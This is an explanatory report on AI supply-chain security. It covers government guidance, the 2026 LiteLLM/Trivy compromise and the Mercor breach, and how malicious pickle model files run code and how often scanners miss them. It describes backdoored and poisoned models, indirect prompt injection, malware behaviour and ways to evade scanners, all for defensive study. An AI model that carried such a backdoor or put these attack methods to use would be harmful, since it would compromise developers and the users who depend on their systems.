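# Supply chain and asset security in AI development

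## What an AI system is built from and how its parts can be compromised

An AI supply chain consists of the data, models, software, hardware and outside services that developers use to build an AI system, together with the people who supply them. Almost no developer makes all of these parts. Supply chain security means making sure nobody has interfered with the parts that come in. Asset security means protecting what the developer already holds, such as models, data and passwords. The two overlap because one organisation's assets are often part of another's supply chain. For example, if an intruder alters a model on its maker's servers, everyone who later downloads it gets the altered copy.

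### The parts of one system

Suppose an insurance company wants a program that reads claim letters and drafts replies. Training a language model from scratch would cost too much, so the company's engineers download an already trained one, called the base model, from a model repository. A model repository is a public site, such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download models and datasets. Most of the download consists of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that hold nearly all of its abilities. The engineers then fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on a smaller set of examples close to the intended task.

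Some of those examples are the insurer's own old letters, and others come from a data broker. The rest are collected by a crawler, a program that visits public web pages and copies their text. Other programs remove duplicates, filter out rubbish and cut the text into pieces that the model can process. These programs are also part of the supply chain. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI, gives the example of a compromised software package that silently changes training data as it passes through. It also counts the recipe for mixing sources as a part to protect. A developer might draw 80% of the text from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums, and anyone who can edit these percentages can change the model without altering any of the documents.

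Training uses a framework such as PyTorch, a library of ready-made code for building and training models. The framework needs other packages, called dependencies, and these need further packages, called indirect dependencies, which the engineers may never have heard of. Build tools fetch the packages, assemble them into a working environment and start the training run. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do the arithmetic. These chips come with their own low-level software, the drivers and firmware. The insurer rents its GPUs from a cloud company, which also stores the data and the checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through training.

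The insurer relies on more suppliers once the model is in use. An inference server takes in letters and returns drafts, and a tracking service stores the results of experiments. For difficult letters, the insurer pays for a larger model that another company hosts and reaches it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. A gateway program sends each request to one of the two models. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes much of this surrounding software as young and fast-changing, and notes that organisations often run it outside their hardened production systems.

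The insurer has reason to check where each of these parts came from and what people have done to it since. A part's provenance is the record of this history, and several tools help establish it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. It changes if any byte of the file changes, so the engineers can check a download by comparing its hash with the one the maker published. A digital signature, which the maker produces with a private key, lets others check who vouched for a file and that the file has not changed since. An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made a file or what state a machine is in. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) does the same for an AI system. Model cards and datasheets are structured documents that describe a model or a dataset, including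 its origin, intended use and limits.

### Tampering, theft and outage

Security engineers classify harm to these parts by whether the system loses integrity (tampering), confidentiality (theft) or availability (outage).

Tampering means changing a part so that it no longer does what its users expect. In 2024 attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it also unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware. The case appears in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) issued jointly with agencies of seven other countries. Attackers can also alter training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, which is called data poisoning. One possible result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A backdoored model at the insurer might draft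 sensible replies to most letters but recommend payment for every letter that contains a certain odd phrase.

Theft is obtaining weights, data or credentials without permission. *Securing the AI Agent* describes a mundane example in which a web server accidentally exposes a configuration file containing an organisation's API keys. The thief can use the keys at the organisation's expense and the rest of the file to map its AI systems. The owner may not notice the theft, because the thief only takes a copy.

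Outage means that a system, or a part it needs, stops working or becomes too slow to use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), includes energy-latency attacks in this category. In these attacks, the attacker only needs to be able to send the model requests, and chooses ones that take unusually large amounts of computation to answer. Outages can also happen without an attacker. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of the security problems that developers discuss online, counts both accidental and hostile conditions as security issues. If the company behind the insurer's hosted model withdraws it, the difficult letters pile up just as they would after an attack.

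NIST calls the loss of confidentiality "privacy", and for generative AI it adds a fourth aim, misuse, in which an attacker gets round a developer's restrictions on a model's output. A single weakness can lead to several kinds of harm. On an inference server without a password, according to *Securing the AI Agent*, an intruder can copy the model, poison it, or use up expensive GPU time. The distinction between kinds of harm still matters when choosing defences. A hash reveals that a file has changed but doesn't stop anyone copying it, and neither a hash nor a lock helps when a supplier goes out of business.

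### How AI differs from ordinary software

A programmer can learn what an ordinary program does by reading its code, but a language model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are learned in training rather than written by a programmer. The code describes how to combine the weights with the input, and it looks much the same for a good model and a sabotaged one. The Coalition for Secure AI explains that what a model has learned is spread across a vast number of weighted connections, whereas an ordinary application keeps sensitive information in specific places in memory. An inspector therefore cannot find sabotage in the weights by looking for a suspicious line. Changes to a few weights may also have no visible effect until they pass some threshold, after which the model behaves very differently.

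To change an ordinary program, attackers must reach its code or the code of a dependency, but to change a model they may only need to publish a web page that a crawler later collects as training data. NIST concludes that conventional practices, such as scanning model files for known vulnerabilities, handle some of the risks, but that detecting a poisoned model requires new methods.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) gives three structural reasons why conventional defences fall short. The first is non-determinism. Two training runs on the same data can end in slightly different weights, so a suspicious customer cannot repeat the run and expect an identical file. The second is behavioural coupling, which means that a change in one component shifts the behaviour of others even though their code stays the same. The third is multi-parent lineage. The insurer's model derives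 from a base model, a purchased dataset and thousands of web pages, each with its own history, but conventional dependency lists were designed for code.

A model file is both data and a potential program. Serialization turns a model in memory into a file, and loading the file reverses it. Some file formats can hold only numbers and descriptions, but others can hold instructions that the computer carries out while it loads the file, so the insurer's engineers might run a stranger's program just by loading a model. Data and instructions can also be confused when the model is in use. NIST points out that a language model receives both through the same channel, so a sentence hidden in a claim letter can act as a command, which is called indirect prompt injection.

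An AI system also has the older security risks of ordinary software. The insurer could lose its model to a stolen password as easily as to an attack that requires knowledge of machine learning.

### The 2023 Guidelines

In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with partners including the Australian Signals Directorate (2023). CISA (2023) counted 23 organisations behind the guidelines and stressed that they apply to all types of AI systems, not just the most advanced models. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation. Four topics in the development section concern what a system consists of and who keeps track of it.

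The agencies ask developers to assess and monitor their suppliers throughout a system's life, and to hold them to the same standards they apply to other software. Models, data, libraries and external APIs should be well secured, well documented and from verified sources. For critical systems, developers should be ready to switch to an alternative if a supplier fails to meet these standards. The agencies also point to SLSA, a framework for tracking attestations about how software was produced. Elsewhere in the Guidelines, they tell developers to treat third-party models and serialized weights as untrusted code, scan them, and open them only in isolation.

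The advice on assets covers models, data and software, as well as prompts, user feedback, logs, and assessments of what a model can do. These assessments could help an attacker because they describe the model's potentially unsafe capabilities and the ways it fails. Developers should know where each asset is, control its versions, and be able to restore a known good state after a compromise.

Documentation should cover the creation, operation and upkeep of models, datasets and system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). The agencies want it to include the sources of training data, the intended scope and limits, hashes or signatures, retention periods, how often to review the documentation, and likely failures. They suggest model cards, data cards and software bills of materials (SBOMs) as formats.

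Technical debt is the cost that builds up when engineers take shortcuts to get quick results. At the insurer, it might be a script that loads any model file without checking it, which someone wrote to meet a deadline and nobody replaced. The agencies accept that some debt is normal, but expect AI projects to carry a lot of it because development moves fast and the field lacks settled protocols and interfaces. They want developers to track it from the start and to plan for retiring the system.

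The agencies make these requests because they think a component's provider should be responsible for its risks. They observe that fewer and fewer systems have just one provider and one user, and that people who build on an outside component usually cannot see enough of it to judge its risks. The provider should therefore either remove a risk or tell those further down the chain what they are accepting. This principle is sensible, but it depends on suppliers who can be found and held to their obligations. When the supplier is an anonymous account on a model repository, the burden falls back on the insurer.

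The Guidelines are also general and set no threshold for adequate scanning or sufficient documentation. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code that builds on them, is more specific. Under the code, an organisation that deploys a poorly documented model must be able to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and share the document with end-users. Developers who scrape public data should record at least the source, such as the page's URL, and the date and time of collection. People tend to discover poisoned data after training, if at all, and without such a record a developer can't check whether a poisoned page went into the model. A European standard, EN 304 223, followed in December 2025 and draws on both texts, as techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026).

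### The joint guidance of March 2026

The 2023 Guidelines follow the stages of an AI system's life, whereas the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) goes through the system's components. The directorate published it alone in October 2025 and reissued it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each of five kinds of component, the guidance lists key questions, risks and mitigations. One of the questions is "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?"

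| Component | Risks | Main mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Poor or biased data; poisoning; attackers extracting training data from the finished model | Trusted sources; quarantine and testing; filtering; hashes and signatures; removing sensitive details |
| Models | Malicious code in a saved file; poisoned weights and backdoors; malware hidden among the weights; inputs that evade the model | Safe file formats; a registry of approved versions; performance tests; monitoring of inputs and outputs |
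| Software | Vulnerable libraries; malicious packages with names close to those of popular ones | Malware scans; SBOMs; minimum permissions; security patches |
| Infrastructure and hardware | Weaknesses in the drivers and firmware of AI chips; new protocols between machines | Signed drivers and firmware; verified boot; separate management networks |
| Third-party services | A supplier's poor security or its own suppliers; other customers on shared machines; unclear responsibilities | Vendor assessments; audit rights; contract terms on data use and continuity |

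The agencies acknowledge that several of these measures have limits. A matching hash proves only that a file is the one its source published. If the insurer's data broker bought poisoned letters and then computed the hash, the file will still pass the check. Performance tests compare a model's answers with a reference set, so they are unreliable if someone has poisoned that set too. The agencies also warn that the effectiveness of security tools for AI, a growing market, "can be hard to verify".

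The agencies recommend reproducible builds, in which a developer releases a model's components and build instructions so that users can build the model themselves and confirm the result with a checksum, a kind of hash. This works for much ordinary software, but for large models it looks weaker than described. Users would have to pay for the training again, and because of non-determinism, the rebuilt model may fail to match even if nothing was tampered with.

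According to the Australian Signals Directorate's list of changes to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the partners added advice in March that organisations should keep external data on isolated systems and test it there before moving it to internal ones. Organisations should also test a model's performance at the start and periodically afterwards, assess the integrity of the whole supply chain, and revise their risk management to take account of AI. A comparison of the two editions shows that the partners now also tell organisations to require and maintain AIBOMs or an equivalent, whereas in 2025 they described AIBOMs as an emerging aid. They also added a registry of approved model versions and an explicit call for due diligence on vendors. The 2026 edition mentions agents, AI systems that take actions on their own, only briefly. The NSA (2026), the Australian agency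 and others released separate guidance on agents on 30 April 2026.

The new edition also replaces survey figures with vaguer wording. In October 2025 the Australian agency cited surveys in which about 65% of organisations had suffered an AI-related data leak, 13% had reported breaches of their AI systems, and about 25% had fallen victim to data poisoning. In March 2026 the first figure became "the majority" and the other two became "several organisations". The change seems right for poisoning at least, since organisations can report only the poisoning they detect, and the same guidance describes poisoning as hard to detect. But it leaves readers with expert advice and a handful of cases, without any measure of how often these attacks happen or how well the defences work.

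### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have tried to fill that gap in several ways. An incident report shows that an attack succeeded against a real organisation, and often how. Such reports are a poor guide to how often attacks happen, because victims don't notice every attack and some don't report the ones they do notice. Scans of whole model repositories produce counts, but these depend on what the scanner can recognise, and a flagged file may be harmless.

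In a controlled experiment, researchers poison a dataset or plant a backdoor themselves and compare the result with a clean model. This is the best way to learn what effects an attack has and how much poison it needs, but it doesn't show whether anyone outside the laboratory could get that poison into a real training set. Tests of defences have a similar limit. A scanner or filter that stops every attack in a test may still miss attacks the testers didn't think of, including new ones designed by an attacker who knows how it works.

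Proofs can rule out whole classes of attack if their assumptions hold. Cryptography has many such proofs, which is why digital signatures offer precise guarantees. NIST notes that widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable security proofs, and that some existing proofs instead show limits on what popular defences can achieve. Developers mostly adopt AI defences because they appear to work, so a new attack can overturn the evidence for them.

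Documentation audits count how many models and datasets come with a record of origin, licence or limits. Auditors can spot missing entries much more easily than false ones. Legal texts specify what developers must record and whom they must show it to, but checking whether developers comply requires one of the other methods.

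## What incident reports show about compromised software libraries

In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a Python program call more than a hundred language model services through one interface. The insurer's gateway program, which sends each request to one of two models, is the same kind of software. Most users install LiteLLM from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site that distributes Python packages. For about two and a half hours on 24 March, people who downloaded the newest LiteLLM from PyPI got a version that stole their passwords and keys. One victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Several of the companies involved have published findings that together show how the attack moved from one company to the next.

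### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attack started with Trivy, a free scanner that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Its maker, Aqua Security, keeps the code on GitHub, a site where developers store code and run automated jobs on it. One of these jobs took code from proposed changes, which strangers can submit, and ran it with the project's own privileges. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) explains that the attackers used this job to steal an access token, which works as a password for programs. The theft happened in late February, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, and the attackers kept their access.

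On 19 March, attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, numbered 0.69.4. They also altered two small programs that developers use to run Trivy in their build pipelines, the automated steps that test, scan and publish software. A pipeline often requests such a program by a version tag, and anyone who controls the program's repository can point an existing tag at different code. The attackers did this to 76 of the 77 tags on one program and all seven on the other. They copied the original authors' names, dates and messages, so the history looked normal at a glance. The malware searched the machine for credentials and then let the real scan run, so users saw the results they expected. Aqua's team contained the attack after about three hours, but some pipelines could still fetch altered code until the next morning.

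LiteLLM's build pipeline ran the scanner Trivy as a safety check. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko found that the script installed the newest version without checking the file against a known hash. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists two more causes: all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and the long-lived credentials for publishing releases were stored there. The scanner could therefore read the PyPI publishing token, which it did not need.

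### Two malicious releases

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers used the stolen token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and they uploaded 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attackers appear to have bypassed the project's pipeline and uploaded the files directly. The malicious code was not in the source on GitHub, so a developer could not have found it by reading that source.

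Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) explains that LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 carried the same malware but started it differently. In 1.82.7, it ran when a program used LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malware ran even if the user never used LiteLLM. It collected cloud credentials, database passwords and server login keys, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It also installed a second program that checked for further instructions. If the malware was running in a cluster of centrally managed machines and had the right credentials, it tried to spread through the cluster.

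A bug in the malware exposed the attack. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, researchers at FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48, after version 1.82.8 had launched so many copies of itself that their system crashed. The attackers then flooded the public discussion of the problem with spam and used a maintainer's account to close it. Without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

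Datadog traces several other compromises in the same week to the same campaign. From 20 March the attackers spread a worm through npm, the main package index for JavaScript. The worm stole publishing tokens, looked up which packages each token could publish, and released new versions of those packages containing a copy of itself. On 23 March the attackers compromised Checkmarx, another maker of security scanners. On 27 March they published two malicious versions of Telnyx, a telephone-services library on PyPI, which downloaded more malware hidden in the audio data of a sound file. The Trivy malware contained the name TeamPCP, a known criminal group. Aqua Security notes that the label could be a false flag, but considers the attribution plausible because the code and targets resemble those of the group's earlier attacks.

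### What the download counts mean

PyPI's *Incident Report* on the LiteLLM attack counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. The first user report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the releases 2 hours 32 minutes after it. LiteLLM's announcements put the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible, because PyPI imposed the quarantine and FutureSearch discovered the attack 69 minutes after the first upload.

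PyPI also estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned, meaning they took the newest version instead of a fixed one. This can be checked against LiteLLM's normal rate of 15 to 20 million installs a week, or around 1,700 a minute. At that rate, about 258,000 installs would be expected over 152 minutes, and 119,000 is 46% of them. The share is 53% at 15 million installs a week and 39% at 20 million.

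The calculation assumes that downloads ran at their average rate during the two and a half hours of the attack. The attack happened on a Tuesday, so if developers install more software on working days than at weekends, the expected number of downloads was higher and the unpinned share lower. The calculation also counts every download of a malicious version as an ordinary install, although security researchers and automated scanners download packages too.

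Estimating the number of victims from downloads is even harder. A single build pipeline may download the same package hundreds of times a day, while a company that keeps an internal copy may download it once and install it on many machines. Some people who received LiteLLM version 1.82.7 never used the component that contained the malware. The security firm CloudSEK tried to count organisations instead, and estimated that more than 2,500 were exposed, along with 434,000 build pipelines. According to Codekeeper's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposed 2,500+ Organizations*, CloudSEK calls these figures reconstructed exposure and doesn't present them as proof that any particular organisation was breached. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, omits this caveat and describes the same numbers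 as organisations and pipelines that the attack affected.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce data for training AI models. In early April it confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it, along with what it said were thousands of other companies. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) noted that Mercor was the first victim of the whole campaign to officially acknowledge a breach, about a week after the malicious LiteLLM releases.

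Mercor gave more detail in June. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to the people affected, said that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. PyPI's quarantine on 24 March therefore didn't end the breach. Mercor (2026) also announced that its investigation was complete. It said that the intruder had reached sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, that the effect on customers' information was very limited, and that no employee data was involved.

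The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The gang posted samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, put the gang's claim at hundreds of gigabytes. Nobody has publicly explained how Lapsus$ obtained the data, although security researchers believe it was working with TeamPCP.

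Some press reports mixed up the two accounts. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) presented the four terabytes as Mercor's finding, but Mercor gave no total in its statements. The article also describes a lawsuit alleging that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people. This would be less than 1% of five million, so the lawsuit's figure and Mercor's "very limited subset" could both be accurate. Mercor also made a mistake in its official letter, calling LiteLLM a code scanning tool, apparently confusing it with Trivy.

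Mercor's customers worried more about their own training methods, which a rival could copy, than about the contractors' details. The Next Web, citing Wired, said that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI was investigating but had not paused its projects. Meta later said it had ended the relationship, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor said in June that all frontier labs had increased their work with it, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

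### Where the chain could have broken

The attackers needed LiteLLM's pipeline to run a malicious version of Trivy, a token to still work, and users to install a new release immediately. Developers can defend against each of these conditions.

Pinning the build steps, which means requesting one exact version of each program, would have kept the malicious Trivy out. LiteLLM's script now requests Trivy 0.69.3. But the script, as Korolevski and Polkovnychenko print it, still installs the file without checking its hash, so it would not detect a different file published under the same version number. Version tags did not protect pipelines that used the two altered helper programs, because the attackers had changed what the tags pointed to. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags. Aqua Security recommends that developers request such programs by the full commit hash, which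 identifies one recorded state of the code and which an attacker can't redirect.

Short-lived publishing credentials would probably have made the stolen token useless. Under PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, a project names the pipeline that may publish its releases, and PyPI gives that pipeline a short-lived token for each release. Aqua Security lists Trivy 0.69.4 as available for a little over three hours on 19 March. If LiteLLM's pipeline fetched that version then, the attackers held the publishing token for more than four days before they used it. Both LiteLLM and Telnyx have since adopted Trusted Publishers.

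Malware inside the pipeline can get around this defence by requesting a fresh token and using it immediately. Dholakia and Jaff therefore planned to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments. LiteLLM introduced a new pipeline along these lines at the end of March, but it suffered a second attack on 21 October 2026. This time, LiteLLM reports, its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, which again stole credentials. The release's signature was genuine, so customers who checked it would have found no problem.

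Lock files protect people who install a library by recording the exact version and hash of every package a program uses, including indirect dependencies. The installer rejects anything that doesn't match. In the March attack, some developers received LiteLLM as an indirect dependency of another package, such as a framework for building AI agents, and may not have known they had it. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the program with its dependencies, was not affected because its build used fixed versions and did not draw on the compromised packages.

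PyPI warns that the common command "pip freeze" doesn't make a true lock file, because it records names and versions but not hashes. Without hashes, a developer could unknowingly install a malicious file that someone with a stolen token had added to an old, trusted release. PyPI has now closed most of this gap by refusing new files for any release more than 14 days old. Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation who announced the change, knew of no attack that had exploited the gap. Even a proper lock file only preserves what the developer accepted when making it, so anyone who refreshed theirs around noon UTC on 24 March could have locked in the malware.

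### Waiting periods and urgent patches

A waiting period makes the installer ignore very recent releases, such as those less than three days old in PyPI's example. The installer uv already has this setting, and PyPI expected in its report that pip, the standard installer, would gain an easy version of it in April 2026. Even a one-day wait would have been enough in March, since PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM releases in under three hours and the Telnyx releases in 3 hours 42 minutes. Aqua Security's commercial product benefited from a similar delay, because the company adds changes from the free version of Trivy only after some time and a security review, and it never took in version 0.69.4.

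However, a waiting period also delays fixes. If a library's maintainers fix a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, a customer who waits three days stays exposed for three more days. PyPI's solution is to combine the waiting period with a scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used tools for updating packages, skip the wait for security updates by default, and a developer can also set the wait to zero for a single installation. This seems a reasonable compromise, though a tool can make the exception only if someone has already identified the release as a security fix.

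Delaying updates can be a serious problem. *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, the study of developers' online discussions, found that the most frequent complaint about dependencies concerned outdated packages with known vulnerabilities. A team that locks its dependencies after reading about LiteLLM and then forgets to update them reduces the uncommon risk of installing a compromised release but takes on the more common risk of running packages with known vulnerabilities.

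Another objection is that waiting works only if somebody else finds the malware first. FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware because it had installed the package. If every user waited three days, an attacker might program the malware to stay inactive for four. But victims aren't the only ones who find malware. Security researchers regularly scan PyPI for it, and reports from a group of trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine of Telnyx. Telnyx was quarantined 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report, compared with 1 hour 12 minutes for LiteLLM, so automation hasn't yet made the response reliably faster. For most projects, waiting a few days still seems worthwhile, because the delay does almost no harm on the many days when there is no urgent patch.

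### Other ways in

Attackers had compromised AI libraries before LiteLLM. In December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI. They didn't need to steal a credential because nobody had registered that name there. PyTorch's developers kept a dependency with the same name on their own site, but the installer gave priority to the copy on PyPI, so people who installed PyTorch's nightly test versions on Linux received the attacker's package.

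The 2024 cryptocurrency-mining case involved Ultralytics, a library for recognising objects in images. Larson describes how the attackers compromised the project's automated workflows on GitHub and then its PyPI token. PyPI removed four malicious versions. According to *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, users did much of the detection. They noticed that the package on PyPI didn't match the source code, and developers of other programs that relied on Ultralytics found miners running in their applications. Mining is easier to notice than password theft because it uses a lot of computing power.

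In May 2026, after the LiteLLM compromise, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the official library of the French AI company Mistral, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the later attack. LiteLLM was unaffected this time because it calls Mistral's service directly instead of using the library. Having fewer dependencies is also a defence, although it means writing and maintaining more code.

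PyPI says attackers usually distribute malware by creating new packages, often with names that resemble well-known ones, rather than by adding it to popular libraries. Its staff must look for these packages among 700 to 800 new projects a day. AI coding assistants also sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register an invented name and wait for developers to install the package. A lock file doesn't help, because it records the hash of the attacker's package just as it would for any other. A waiting period helps only if the attacker registered the name in the last few days. Before installing an unfamiliar package for the first time, developers have to check who publishes it and whether anyone else uses it.

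### How common such attacks are

Incident reports can't show how often software libraries are compromised, since they leave out attacks that nobody noticed or disclosed. The attacks described here were conspicuous because the LiteLLM malware crashed a machine, the Ultralytics malware used up processing power, and Lapsus$ advertised its claims about Mercor. Even in a well-documented campaign, most victims stay silent. When Mercor said that thousands of companies were affected, it was the only one that had officially confirmed a breach.

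*Securing the AI Supply Chain* draws on about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub projects linked to AI models. The researchers used a trained classifier to pick out 312,868 that seemed to concern security, and analysed 753 of these by hand. Problems with the security of dependencies came up in 24% of the sample. These included outdated packages, doubts about untrusted sources and some confirmed malware. Problems with the integrity of data, such as tampering or harmful content in a dataset, came up in under 4%.

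These percentages are shares of what developers discuss in public, so they are a poor measure of how often attacks occur. The study also counts accidents, and its largest category, at 35%, consists of incompatible files and software that cause crashes or instability. About 13% of the discussions the researchers checked did not concern security, and they removed these before the analysis. They looked only at open-source projects, which they chose in January 2025, more than a year before the TeamPCP campaign. Like incident reports, the study misses thefts that nobody has noticed.

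Official vulnerability records would be a worse guide. Only 320 of the 312,868 discussions, about one in a thousand, were linked to an entry in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. To estimate how often attackers compromise AI libraries, researchers would have to inspect a random sample of releases, including ones that nobody had complained about.

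## How loading a model file can run code, and how well scanners catch it

Some model file formats can hold instructions that run when the file is loaded. Someone who publishes a model can therefore sometimes get others to run their code through the model file alone, whereas the LiteLLM attackers first had to take over a popular library.

### A file made of instructions

Most AI software is written in Python, which includes a serialization module called pickle that can save almost any object in a program's memory. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. A small interpreter inside Python, the pickle machine, carries out the instructions in order. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile of values that instructions add to or take from at the top. Most instructions do routine work, such as putting a number on the stack or filling a list, but a few import a function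 from the software on the computer or call one imported earlier.

Pickle has these instructions because some objects need more than plain values to rebuild. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, give the example of a library that reads a model's weights from a separate file. The library's programmer attaches a rule to the object: to restore it, call the weight-reading function with this file name. Pickle writes the rule into the saved file, and loading the file then involves four steps:

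1. Import the weight-reading function and put it on the stack.
2. Put the file name on the stack.
3. Take both off, call the function with the file name, and put the result on the stack.
4. Stop and return whatever is on top.

The function in step 3 doesn't have to read weights. For example, a file that imports Python's print function and calls it with the word "hello" would display that word to anyone who loaded the file. An attacker would choose a function that passes commands to the operating system, which would run them with all the permissions of the person loading the model. Python's documentation warns against loading pickles from untrusted sources, but it isn't always obvious that a file contains one, because PyTorch and other frameworks often wrap pickles inside an archive.

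### Code that comes with the model

Some models need extra code as well as weights. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, includes the code for common designs. For unusual designs, a developer can switch on an option called trust_remote_code, which lets the library download Python files from the model's repository and run them. This can happen even if the weights are in a safe format.

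*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.7%. The researchers ran several model-file scanners on the repositories they collected, and the scanners reported nothing in the code that runs during loading. This is weak evidence that the code is clean, since these scanners mainly inspect serialized models. Tools for analysing ordinary code raised many alarms, but most were trivial. A search for malware signatures found matches in 7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, and over four-fifths of the matches were for a 3D graphics file format.

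As of October 2025, none of the five model-sharing sites in the study fully isolated custom code from the rest of the user's computer. Some developers didn't realise they needed protection. In 612 online discussions and code changes, Siddiq and colleagues found people who thought the option only let the library read a model's description, and others who confused it with pinning a version. An engineer who reads the code and decides to trust it should also pin the version, as with any other dependency.

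### Blocklist scanners

Scanners are the most widely deployed protection against malicious pickles, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). A typical scanner works out which functions a file would import, without running the file, and checks them against a blocklist of dangerous ones. Kellas and colleagues tested Protect AI's scanner, ModelScan, on 252 legitimate and 84 malicious models. It missed nine of the malicious models and wrongly flagged 16 of the legitimate ones. Five of the nine missed models used functions that weren't on its blocklist.

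A stricter scanner misses fewer malicious models but raises more false alarms, because legitimate models use some of the same functions as attackers. For example, the YOLO image-recognition models use a general Python function for looking up part of an object, which attackers can also use. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners on 959 legitimate and 92 malicious models. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught every malicious model it could process but also flagged 28.7% of the legitimate ones. Another scanner, Fickling, accepts only a very short list of functions by default and flagged 99.5% of the legitimate models, so its warnings barely helped distinguish malicious models from legitimate ones.

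Qin and colleagues also collected Hugging Face's own scan results for 8,859 pickle files from popular recent repositories. The site had marked about a third of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected those 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Engineers who see this many warnings will probably start to ignore them.

The "safe" label can be wrong too. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) uploaded seven malicious and four harmless test files of their own to Hugging Face. Hugging Face labelled four of the malicious files unsafe, labelled two safe because none of its scanners supported their format, and never finished processing the other. It also labelled two of the harmless files unsafe. Scanners do far worse against deliberate evasion. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) reports that its techniques got past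 even the best-performing scanner in up to 89% of cases.

### Allowing only what a model needs

A restricted loader limits what a pickle can do while it loads. PyTorch's version, called weights_only, allows a short list of functions for rebuilding arrays of numbers and refuses everything else. It has been the default since PyTorch 2.6. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, it stopped all 84 malicious models but loaded only 157 of the 252 legitimate ones (62.3%).

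The loader is probably more usable than that figure suggests. The 252 models came from 16 libraries, and the loader accepted every model from 12 of them and none from the other four. One of those four, the newer of two YOLO libraries, supplied 51 of the models. In a separate survey of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, 15.4% had at least one model that the loader would refuse. However, some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models will load, which leaves their users dependent on scanners again.

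PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, creates a separate allowlist for each library. It analyzes the library's source code and the type of model the user expects to find which other object types that model can contain. It then lists the functions needed to rebuild each type. The resulting lists let a pickle call only 61 to 64 functions. The analysis can miss parts that a program adds to an object later, so PickleBall replaces a forbidden import with a dummy and raises an error only if the model uses the dummy.

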